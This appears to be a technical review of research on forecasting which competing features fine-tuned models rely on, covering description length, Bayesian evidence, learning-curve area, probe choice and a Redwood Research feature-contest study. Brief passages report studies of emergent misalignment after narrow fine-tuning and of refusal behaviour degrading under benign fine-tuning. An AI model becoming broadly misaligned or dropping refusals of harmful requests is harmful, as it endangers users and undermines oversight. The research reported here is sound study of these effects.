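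The width of the prior is a more serious problem for comparing features. Making a Gaussian prior ten times wider adds about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits for every weight that the labels determine precisely, even though the trained probe's predictions hardly change. If one feature depends on 10 such weights and another on 50, the wider prior adds 33 bits to the first feature's code and 166 to the second's. If the second code was 100 bits shorter before, it is now 33 bits longer, and the ranking has reversed.

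This sensitivity can be large in practice. Lotfi and colleagues estimated the evidence for 25 image networks with the Laplace method. Networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy under strong weight decay but lower test accuracy under weak weight decay, although the accuracies changed little between the two settings. An earlier paper, *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, tuned the weight decay and found that higher evidence generally went with higher accuracy.

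Tuning also helped in the later experiment, but only partly. When all layers shared one tuned weight decay, the correlation was positive across all the networks but still negative among the plain convolutional ones. Immer and colleagues tuned weight decay for their probes, so the results with badly chosen priors do not apply directly to their rankings. There is no general rule for how many such settings to tune.

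Some of these failures come from the Laplace approximation rather than the evidence itself. A large network can have many separate groups of good weights, and the approximation counts only one. It also tends to penalise large numbers of weights even when the network computes a simple function. A linear probe trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and weight decay has only one best setting of its weights, so the approximation should be more reliable for it than for probes with hidden layers.

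*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the evidence by pointing to its proven connection with performance on new data. PAC-Bayesian theorems, which place limits on a model's expected error, give better guarantees to models with higher evidence if the Bayesian calculations are correct. Lotfi and colleagues accept the connection but deny that it makes the evidence a good way to choose between trained models, because the model with the better guarantee need not perform better. The primer considers the debate far from settled.

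### From evidence to reliance

For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence gives an exact forecast of a certain kind. Take inputs from all four cells of the grid and label them twice, once by the target feature and once by the spurious feature. The two sets of labels agree on inputs with both features or neither, and these inputs can serve as training data. By the chain rule, the evidence for each full set of labels is the evidence for the shared labels multiplied by the probability of the remaining labels given the shared ones. The shared part cancels, so

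*p*(all target labels) / *p*(all spurious labels) = *p*(remaining target labels | shared labels) / *p*(remaining spurious labels | shared labels)

The right-hand side is the odds that a learner trained on the ambiguous examples follows the target feature on every remaining input rather than the spurious feature on every remaining input. If the target labels take 395 bits and the spurious labels take 385, the odds are 1 to 2¹⁰, or about 1 to 1,000.

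The calculation requires the same probe family and the same prior for both features, so a researcher cannot tune weight decay separately for each. It also compares only two patterns of behaviour, although the learner might follow each feature some of the time. Fine-tuning does not average over weights, and it usually changes the representation too. The evidence might still rank pairs of features correctly, but only an experiment could show that.

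No published study appears to have calculated the evidence for competing features before fine-tuning and then measured which one the model relies on. Immer and colleagues contrast their method with that of Lovering and colleagues because theirs makes no assumption about which features are spurious. They compare representations on a given task rather than rival features within a representation, and they do not measure which features a model relies on.

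In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks prefer features that take up more of the space of possible weights. This is close to asking whether they prefer features with higher evidence, because when a probe's predictions are always certain, the evidence is the share of the prior taken up by weights that get every label right. They trained three kinds of network on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where these features disagreed. All three overwhelmingly followed colour. The ResNet also showed a weaker preference for size, then shape, then orientation.

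To compare how much space each feature occupied, they trained each ResNet to use one feature, shifted its weights by random amounts and retrained it on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that used other features gradually switched to colour. From most to least robust, the features were colour, shape, size and orientation. The order of preference was the same except that size came before shape. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, both orders were ethnicity, gender and age.

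These results fit the idea that networks tend to use features that many settings of the weights can express. But the evidence depends on the prior and on every region that fits the labels, not just on the size of the region around a trained network. The networks also started from random weights. Marty and colleagues accurately forecast when networks switch features, which also gives indirect support, but they used online codes from trained networks, which can differ from the evidence in either direction.

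## Forecasts of reliance tested: description length against learning-curve area

Few researchers have measured extractability before fine-tuning and then checked whether it forecast reliance. Lovering and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test. They measured description length with the online code, fine-tuned five models on pairs of competing features, and recorded how many counterexamples each model needed before it followed the target feature. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis with the area under the learning curve, so the two measures can be compared on the same features and models.

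Their probe was the whole network, retrained to detect one feature at a time. They usually expressed relative extractability as the spurious feature's code length divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. The higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples a model should need.

### Number sequences

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The model was a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The researchers paired it with four target features:

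| Target feature | Target code (kilobits) | Spurious code (kilobits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.0024 |
| Has a repeated number anywhere | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.0015 |
| First number equals the last | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.0009 |

(The two longest codes exceed the 200 kilobits of the uniform code, because the probes overfitted their first small blocks.)

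The training set began with 200,000 sequences, half with both the target feature and a 2, and half with neither. The researchers replaced between 0 and 50% of them with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, the model made no errors once the training set included 200 counterexamples (0.1% of the data). The model still made errors when the target was that the first number equals the last, even with counterexamples making up a large share of the training data.

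This result fits the hypothesis, but the test is coarse. One target was about as easy as its rival and the other three were hundreds of times harder, so almost any measure of difficulty would have separated the first from the rest.

### Twenty pairs of features in English

In the second experiment, models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The experiment covered three rules, and the target feature was whether a sentence obeys the rule being tested. A verb must agree with its subject, as in "the girls are playing". Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negation, so "no girl ever played" is grammatical and "a girl ever played" is not. A verb such as "recognize" can lack an object after "what" but not after "that", so "I know what you recognized" is grammatical and "I know that you recognized" is not.

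The spurious features included sentence length, the presence of particular words, verb tense and whether certain nouns were singular. In one pair, the target was subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the singular noun "lawyer" before the verb, so the new sentence is a counterexample.

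The researchers built 20 such pairs, seven for agreement, four for words like "ever" and nine for missing objects. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained to predict the next word. They also trained an LSTM that started from GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The counterexample rates were 0, 0.1% (two sentences), 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The researchers trained each model three times at each rate, with different random seeds.

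The outcome measured was the lowest counterexample rate at which a model's F-score on the test data exceeded 0.99 (out of 1). The test data contained 1,000 sentences with both features, 1,000 with neither and 1,000 with only the spurious feature. A model that followed the spurious feature would therefore misclassify the spurious-only sentences, a third of the test.

When the target was easier to extract than its rival, models tended to use it even without counterexamples, when both features predicted the training labels perfectly. When the target was much harder to extract, models needed many more counterexamples. T5 generally needed more than the other pretrained language models. The researchers suspect this was because they gave T5 a linear output layer instead of having it answer in text, as it did in pretraining.

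### The two measures side by side

The table shows the Spearman correlation between relative extractability and the counterexample rate each model needed. A measure that forecasts well has a strongly negative correlation. The researchers tried both the ratio of the two features' scores and the difference between them.

| Model | Ratio, description length | Ratio, area | Difference, description length | Difference, area |
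|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | −0.84 | −0.57 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | −0.74 | −0.88 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.52 | −0.54 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.07 |

Neither measure is clearly better. With the ratio, description length gave the better forecast for BERT, the area did for T5, and the two were close for RoBERTa and GPT-2. The correlation averaged over these four models is −0.68 for both measures. With the difference, the averages are −0.71 for description length and −0.67 for the area.

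The tie is not surprising, because the area differs from the online code only in details such as which points on the learning curve it uses and how it weights them. So the gaps for BERT and T5 come from these details or from chance.

The LSTM with GloVe has the largest gap in the table, but that gap is hard to interpret. The model could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even in isolation, so it might have failed on the other nine at any counterexample rate. If the correlation of −0.58 covers only the 11 pairs the model learned, its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.03, which includes zero.

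### Why relative measures forecast better

The researchers also tested whether the difficulty of one feature alone would forecast the outcome:

| Model | Target alone, description length | Target alone, area | Spurious alone, description length | Spurious alone, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | 0.47 | −0.71 | −0.62 |
| T5 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.73 | −0.72 |
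| GPT-2 | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.36 | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.06 |

The signs are mostly as expected, with models needing more counterexamples when the target is hard and fewer when the spurious feature is hard. But the target's difficulty alone was a poor forecast. For example, three of BERT's pairs had target codes of 278, 292 and 299 bits, so a forecast based on the target would be nearly the same for all three. Their spurious codes were 159, 15 and 3,421 bits, which gives spurious-to-target ratios of 0.57, 0.05 and 11.4.

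For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the spurious feature's difficulty alone predicted reliance almost as well as the ratio did. One reason is that the researchers chose spurious features that varied much more in difficulty than the target features. For BERT, target codes ranged from 93 to 443 bits and spurious codes from 12 to 3,421 bits, so the ratio mostly reflected the spurious feature. If the target features had varied as much, their difficulty would probably have mattered more.

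Relative measures did not always forecast better than measures of a single feature. With learning-curve area, the spurious feature alone forecast RoBERTa's behaviour as well as the ratio of the two features did, and BERT's better than the difference did. Combining the two features helped most for T5. With description length, the correlations for T5 were 0.48 for the target feature alone, −0.27 for the spurious feature alone and −0.67 for the ratio.

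Probe accuracy could hardly rank these pairs. BERT and T5 exceeded 99% accuracy on every target feature in isolation, so the easiest and hardest targets were less than one percentage point apart. BERT's code lengths for the same targets varied by a factor of almost five.

### How certain the comparison is

With only 20 pairs, each correlation is uncertain. A common way to approximate a 95% interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it to

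*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert the two ends back. For 20 pairs, the margin is 1.96/√17 = 0.475. BERT's correlation of −0.82 with description length gives *z* = −1.157, so the ends are −1.632 and −0.681, and the interval runs from −0.93 to −0.59. The same calculation for BERT's correlation of −0.64 with the area gives −0.84 to −0.28.

These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes ordinary correlations, and rank correlations vary somewhat more. It also assumes the 20 pairs are independent, but they come from only three grammatical rules and reuse a few kinds of spurious feature. The outcome has only seven possible values, so many pairs must be tied on it.

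The overlap between the two intervals does not settle whether description length was better for BERT. Both correlations use the same outcome, so an unlucky training run would affect them in similar ways, and the difference between them is less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. A test that allows for this dependence needs the correlation between the two measures. Lovering and colleagues list the code lengths for every pair but not the areas, so the paper alone does not provide enough data for the test.

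The table shows how much the comparison depends on the missing number. It gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two measures were equally good, calculated with a standard approximation for correlations that share an outcome.

| Correlation between the two measures | BERT (description length ahead) | T5 (area ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 4% |

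Because the measures are so closely related, the higher correlation is plausible. Description length may therefore really suit BERT better, and the area T5, although there is no obvious reason for this. A researcher choosing a measure for a new model would not know whether that model resembles BERT or T5.

### A different outcome in the final version

The correlations above come from an earlier version of the paper. For the final version, Lovering and colleagues replaced the threshold with a simpler outcome, the test F-score averaged over all the counterexample rates. A measure that forecasts well now has a strong positive correlation with the outcome, because a model that follows the target readily has a high average. They also excluded pairs unless the model could detect each feature in isolation with at least 90% accuracy. For the four pretrained language models, this removed two pairs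 with very difficult spurious features.

| Model | Ratio, description length | Ratio, area |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

(The caption for the area results still describes the old threshold, but their signs fit the new outcome.)

Description length is now ahead for three of the four models, but the area is so far ahead for T5 that the averages are again almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.735. The later version reuses the same models and most of the same pairs, so it is not an independent replication. But it shows that the area's lead for GPT-2 in the earlier version depended on how the researchers analysed the data, while for BERT and T5 the same measure stayed ahead under both analyses.

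Accuracy might have correctly forecast reliance in the two excluded pairs, because a probe's failure to detect a spurious feature indicates that the feature is hard to read. The researchers report, however, that accuracy had no predictive power with or without those pairs. Excluding them lowered the correlation with description length from 0.83 to 0.79 for BERT and from 0.67 to 0.57 for T5.

In the final version, T5 is a clear exception to the advantage of relative measures. The target's code length alone correlated more strongly with the average F-score (−0.91) than the ratio (0.57) or the difference (0.73) did. The spurious feature's code length alone had a correlation of only 0.04.

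### A possible circularity

These forecasts may be partly circular, because measuring the target's code length is a little like running the fine-tuning experiment in advance. To measure it, the researchers trained the whole model to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious feature. Fine-tuning gives these two groups opposite labels, so the model has to learn the same distinction from very similar sentences. A long target code means the model needs many examples to learn this distinction, and the counterexample rate determines how many it gets.

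The circularity objection applies much less to the spurious feature's code length. Its probe learns to tell sentences with only the spurious feature from sentences with neither feature. Both groups are labelled ungrammatical in fine-tuning, so the task does not train the model to distinguish them. In the earlier analysis, the spurious feature's code length alone predicted the outcome for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 much better than the target's alone did, so circularity cannot explain most of the success with those three models. It is a more serious concern for T5, where the target's code length accounted for nearly all of the predictive power in the final version.

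The researchers measured the target indirectly because it is hard to write natural sentences that have the target feature without a spurious one. For instance, a sentence that uses "ever" correctly normally contains a trigger such as "no", and a model could memorise the triggers. The researchers could make number sequences that had only the target, so they compared the indirect method with a direct one that separated these sequences from those with neither feature.

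| Target feature | Indirect measurement (kilobits) | Direct measurement (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 193.92 |
| Has a repeated number anywhere | 242.19 | 248.68 |
| First number equals the last | 397.64 | 607.46 |

Both methods put the features in the same order, which is some evidence that the indirect method measures the difficulty of the target. But the direct code was 53% longer for the hardest feature, and an error of that size could easily change the order of the English targets, which were much closer together. The check also does not answer the main objection, because the direct method retrains the same network that the researchers later fine-tune. Measuring the code length with a probe on frozen representations would separate the forecast from the outcome more clearly.

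The indirect method also has the practical drawback of requiring labelled counterexamples. A developer with enough of them to measure the target's code length could add them to the training data instead.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers also adapt language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether description length also forecasts reliance in this setting.

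The researchers gave GPT-2 the opening words of film reviews and trained it to continue them, using a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. A separate model scored how positive each text was. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text if it did not. The features were mostly in short prefixes they added to the prompts. As in the supervised experiments, most training prompts had both features or neither, and a varying share had only the spurious feature.

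The table lists the six tasks with their relative description length, averaged over five runs of the probe. The last column gives the counterexample rate at which GPT-2 began to earn a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative description length | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Begins with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
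| High rating out of ten | "Review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign, placed first | 1.33 | 0 |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign, placed second | 1.58 | 0 |
| Begins with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0 |

Description length predicts this order. Without any counterexamples, GPT-2's average reward on prompts where the features disagreed also rose with relative description length. But there are only six tasks, and they are not independent. The first and last use the same two features with their roles swapped, and two others differ only in symbol order. The ratios of 0.57 and 0.65 each varied by about 0.05 between runs of the probe, so the order of those two tasks is uncertain.

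The result for the hardest target is also weaker than it looks, because the rate of 50% does not show that GPT-2 had begun to follow the target. At high counterexample rates, GPT-2's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Negative text is the right response to a prompt with only the spurious feature, so such a model would score well on those prompts without using the target. This behaviour would have produced a low F-score in the supervised experiments, because that score included sentences with both features.

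The researchers discarded training runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. They argue that developers would not normally use a model from a failed run. This is reasonable, but they do not report how many runs they discarded, and their rule removes some kinds of failure but not others. It would have removed a model that always writes positive text, which fails on prompts with neither feature, but kept one that always writes negative text, which does well on them.

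Unlike the supervised experiments in English, these experiments included prompts with only the target feature. Adding counterexamples clearly improved GPT-2's behaviour on these prompts only in the task with ratings. In the other tasks with hard targets, the model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt in its training data, rather than a general rule about the target. A high reward on the counterexamples is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on the target.

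The main pattern was similar in a larger version of GPT-2 and in a second set of tasks, which involved toxic text and had ratios from 0.29 to 3.42. Because of hardware limits, the researchers based the forecast for the larger model on code lengths measured on the smaller one.

They also trained a small transformer to produce rising or falling sequences of digits, using the same four target features as the supervised experiment with number sequences. The ratios were 1.01, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29, so this comparison is less extreme than the original. For the easiest target, the average reward exceeded 0.9 out of 1 when 10% of the training prompts were counterexamples, but the model needed many more counterexamples for the hardest target.

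Cruz and colleagues tested only description length. Their results extend the basic forecast to reinforcement learning but don't show whether learning-curve area or probe accuracy would have done better.

### Later models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between description length and learning-curve area on language models from 2025 or 2026, but several have tested related ideas.

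Some researchers have applied the forecast without fully testing it. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) trained 25 retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a query, from 25 versions of BERT. The researchers used the online code to measure how easily a probe could extract a person's gender and occupation from biographies. Gender was easier to extract than occupation in both BERT and the retrievers, but the gap was relatively smaller in the retrievers. Citing the supervised results, they inferred that the retrievers should be slightly less likely to use gender as a shortcut.

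Other results from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues show why such an inference needs a direct test. The retrievers performed differently for male and female queries, and this bias persisted after the researchers removed gender from the representations. They concluded that the bias probably came from the queries or the documents. Extractability also predicted overall search performance poorly, although gender extractability correlated strongly with performance on questions that required information about gender. A feature's extractability can therefore matter for a small part of a task without showing up in the total score.

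Relative extractability and the counterexample rate may not be enough to forecast how far a model follows a spurious feature, because the training method may also affect this. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with two newer methods that learn from human preferences. It tested them on mathematics, following instructions and answering questions about documents, with the spurious correlation present at a rate of 10% or 90%. Models often did worse at the higher rate, but not always, and no method was best throughout.

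Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. The misalignment is uneven, so a model may answer some test questions badly and others well. Activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards, both in pretrained models and in versions already trained to follow instructions. The result is a forecast of behaviour on particular questions, not of which of two competing features a model will use.

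Marty and colleagues' study of image networks is still the closest recent test of description length. Their method predicts a number of training examples, while a rank correlation only shows which pairs need more counterexamples. It correctly forecast both the switch from colour to shape and a switch away from the target feature. When a watermark predicted the label better than the digit's shape but was harder to learn, networks relied on shape with moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more. Increasing the number of watermark patterns they had to learn delayed the switch, as predicted from the code lengths. A similar forecast for language models would require converting code lengths into a number of counterexamples, which the experiments on English sentences did not include.

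## How the choice of probe changes the ranking of features

Two researchers can measure the same features in the same network and rank them in opposite orders because they used different probes. How easy a feature is to extract depends on the learner, because learners differ in which rules they can express and how they search for them. Lovering and colleagues used the whole network as the learner, whereas most researchers who measure extractability use a small probe on frozen representations. Success with one kind of learner carries over to the other only if the same features are easy for both.

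### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the principle with encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, an intercepted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the message is almost useless to a reader who cannot.

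They therefore define information relative to a predictive family *V*, a set of functions that each turn an input into probabilities for the label. (The family must also allow the learner to ignore the input and make the same prediction every time.) Usable information is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that the functions *f* in *V* can approach, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest they can approach without seeing the input. If *V* contains every possible function, the difference *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) equals Shannon's mutual information.

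Adding functions to a family cannot raise either loss. For a yes-or-no feature, almost any probe can already predict the overall frequency of each label, so *H*ᵥ(*Y*) stays the same and usable information cannot fall. It may grow much more for one feature than for another, so a more flexible probe can reverse a ranking.

*Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a model fine-tuned with no frozen parameters also counts as a predictive family. The definition therefore covers linear probes, small neural networks and whole retrained networks, although a retrained network takes the text as input rather than a fixed representation.

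Usable information, unlike description length, depends only on the best function in the family, not on how many examples a learner would need to find it. With limited data, a flexible probe may overfit and do worse than a simple one. Accordingly, the guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for estimates from a finite sample weakens as the family becomes more flexible.

### A ranking that reverses

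Suppose a representation has three entries, each +1 or −1. The first two are independent and equally likely to take either value. Feature D holds when these two entries differ (exclusive-or). Feature N matches the third entry 90% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the representation.

| Probe family | Lowest loss, D | Lowest loss, N | Usable information, D | Usable information, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
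| Linear | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| One hidden layer | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The linear probe ranks D last, while the neural probe ranks it first. Neither of the first two entries predicts D on its own, so the best linear probe gives both a weight of zero and predicts a probability of 0.5 every time. Ranking the linear probes by accuracy gives the same order, because a straight line can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which gives 75% for D compared with 90% for N. The representation still determines D completely. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such cases as having high total information but low usable information.

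A linear probe also cannot rank difficult features against each other. If all the entries are independent, a linear probe has zero usable information about the parity of two entries or the parity of eight, although Qiu and colleagues' networks would learn the shorter parity much sooner. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the length of a parity to measure how available it is to a network. The paper also lists other definitions of a simple feature, including one that needs few parameters, one whose decision boundary has few straight pieces and one that a linear probe can decode before training.

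### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that researchers should consider both accuracy and simplicity when choosing a probe. A sufficiently powerful probe would recover all the information about a feature that the original sentence contains, so its score would reveal little about the representation. A very simple probe gives higher scores to representations that directly encode each word's identity, because identity is the best single clue to many grammatical properties.

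To show the trade-off, they trained 100 linear probes for each combination of language, representation and task. They limited the probes' complexity to different degrees, using either the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). They also trained 50 probes with zero to five hidden layers, and measured their complexity by how well each design could memorise shuffled labels.

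A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier on a graph of accuracy against complexity, and the area under this frontier summarises how accurately probes can read a representation across the whole range of complexity.

When probes predicted parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and a code that only identified each word both beat BERT at every nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy. When they trained probes to recover the grammatical links between all the words in a sentence, BERT had a larger area than fastText in four of five languages, including English (0.57 against 0.40). The exception was Marathi, where fastText had the larger area (0.27 against 0.25).

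These experiments compare representations, but researchers could also draw a frontier for each feature within one representation. If one feature's frontier were higher throughout, changing the probe's complexity would not change the ranking. If the frontiers crossed, as they would for D and N, researchers would need to know which level of complexity best matches fine-tuning. Choosing each probe by its Bayesian evidence, as Immer and colleagues did, doesn't identify that level either.

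Pimentel and colleagues warn that the measure of complexity also affects how much structure researchers find in a network. The nuclear norm, for instance, depends on the scale of the representation. If every entry were ten times larger, a probe could make the same predictions with a norm ten times smaller.

### Ten similar probes

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* gives the best-known evidence that description length depends little on the probe. It compares real parts of speech with random word tags using ten probes, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units per layer. The results below are for context-free word vectors (layer 0 of ELMo) and probes with one hidden layer.

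| Hidden units | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) | Ratio of code lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.7 / 96.8 | 166 / 275 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 93.6 / 97.2 | 164 / 295 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 93.6 / 96.6 | 164 / 316 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 93.7 / 95.3 | 163 / 374 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 93.7 / 92.7 | 164 / 438 | 2.7 |

Accuracy was higher for random tags than for real parts of speech in eight of the ten settings, a ranking Voita and Titov consider wrong. Only the two probes with 50 units per layer did better on real parts of speech, probably because they were too small to memorise so many random tags. Both the online and variational codes were shorter for real parts of speech in every setting.

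The order was stable across the ten probes, but the size of the difference varied. Reducing the probe from 1,000 units to 50 hardly changed the code for real tags but lengthened the code for random tags by 59%. Two features closer in difficulty could therefore swap ranks. The probes were also similar, since none was linear and all used the same frozen vectors. Their agreement shows that description length is stable across similar probes, but not that it would match the result of fine-tuning the whole network.

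### Supervision and position

Even two linear probes can give different results on the same representations. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) fine-tuned BERT on 8,000 MNLI pairs and 8,000 of the pairs that McCoy and colleagues designed to expose shortcuts. They tested whether probes could recover the correct answers from one of BERT's last layers.

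A probe trained with the correct answers was 83% accurate on MNLI and 85% accurate on McCoy and colleagues' pairs, which were designed to defeat the shortcuts. This suggests that the model no longer depended on the shortcuts. The other probe was trained without answers to find a direction along which a statement and its negation had opposite values. It was 84% accurate on MNLI but only 62% accurate on McCoy and colleagues' pairs. A measure of how easily a feature can be read therefore depends on how the probe learns, as well as on which rules it can express.

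Where a probe reads the network also matters. When Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux averaged the representations of all the tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes), the supervised probe reached its highest accuracy, but the unsupervised one barely beat chance. They used a single token at the start of the input instead.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect in chat models. Its researchers trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then fine-tuned the models on harmless data. The original probes still separated the two kinds of request as well as before at the request itself. But in models that had become less likely to refuse, they kept only 38% of their original separation at the last token of the chat template. Linear probes trained after fine-tuning recovered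 67%, and a probe with one hidden layer trained before fine-tuning kept 51%.

Even a simple probe may read something other than the intended feature. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), linear probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the whole result.

### Thirty-seven features in competition

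A 2026 study at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared frozen probes with fine-tuning. It covered 37 features of English and Spanish text, including capital letters, emotional tone, medical topics and lying. The researchers could build suitable data for 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features.

In one contest, a fine-tuned model learned to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose. The researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English passages containing code to see whether it had learned to recognise the language or the code, and found that it had learned the language. They tested each pair of features twice, reversing the correlation the second time, which gave 1,326 contests in all.

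The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they had the right features. A program added simple marks such as a random string of characters. Both features in a contest used the same pool of topics, so the topic could not reveal the class.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and three kinds of classifier:

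- **Fine-tuning** updated the whole model, which read a passage and answered X or Y.
- **The passage probe** was a linear classifier that read the frozen model's activations, averaged over every token in the passage.
- **The answer-token probe** was a linear classifier that read the frozen model at the last token of the prompt, just before it would answer.

The researchers measured the winning margin in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. A margin of 2, for example, means the classifier gives one answer a probability of 88% and the other 12%. They averaged the margin over the two kinds of test passage.

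They then gave each feature a single strength, chosen so that the difference between any two features' strengths matched their margin as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If three features had strengths of 9, 5 and 2, the first should beat the second by 4 and the third by 7. To test the strengths, they left out each pair in turn, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the result for the omitted pair.

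| | Frozen probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner predicted in the omitted pair | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |

These results are impressive, but each strength summarizes the results of other contests, and the researchers had to fine-tune the model many times to obtain the fine-tuning strengths. A forecast made before fine-tuning would have to use something measurable in the pretrained model, such as the strengths from frozen probes.

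Passage-probe strengths were a much weaker guide. Across the 37 features, their rank correlation with fine-tuning strengths was 0.63, and the margins in individual contests had an ordinary correlation of 0.52. In an earlier set of 21 features, the strengths had correlated at 0.87, but the probes and fine-tuning disagreed more about the inserted marks and safety-related features that the researchers added later. How well a frozen probe forecasts reliance may therefore depend heavily on which features a study includes.

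### Why the probe follows the larger activation difference

The activation difference for a feature is the average representation of passages that have it minus the average for passages that lack it, with the other feature balanced. The length of this vector closely matched a feature's strength in the passage-probe contests, and a short derivation explains why.

Suppose features A and B each add a fixed vector to the representation:

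*x* = *m* + *a***u** + *b***v**

Here *m* is a baseline, *a* is +½ if A is present and −½ if it is absent, and *b* is defined the same way for B. The activation difference is then **u** for A and **v** for B.

The training data contain passages with both features and passages with neither. Their average representations are *m* + (**u** + **v**)/2 and *m* − (**u** + **v**)/2. A centroid probe assigns a new passage to the class with the nearer average. This is the same as measuring how far the passage lies from *m* along **u** + **v** and choosing "both" if the result is positive.

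A passage with A but not B has the representation *m* + (**u** − **v**)/2, so its score is

(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**)/2 = (‖**u**‖² − ‖**v**‖²)/2

The score is positive when **u** is longer than **v**, so the probe follows A. For a passage with B but not A, the score has the same size and the opposite sign, so the probe again follows A. Any overlap between the two vectors cancels out. For example, if **u** = (3, 1) and **v** = (1, 2), their squared lengths are 10 and 5, and the scores are 2.5 and −2.5.

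Each feature therefore has a single score, half its squared activation difference, and the margin between two features is the difference between their scores. The researchers had found this same form in their contests. It ensures that the results are consistent across any three features, because the margin of the first over the third equals the margin of the first over the second plus that of the second over the third.

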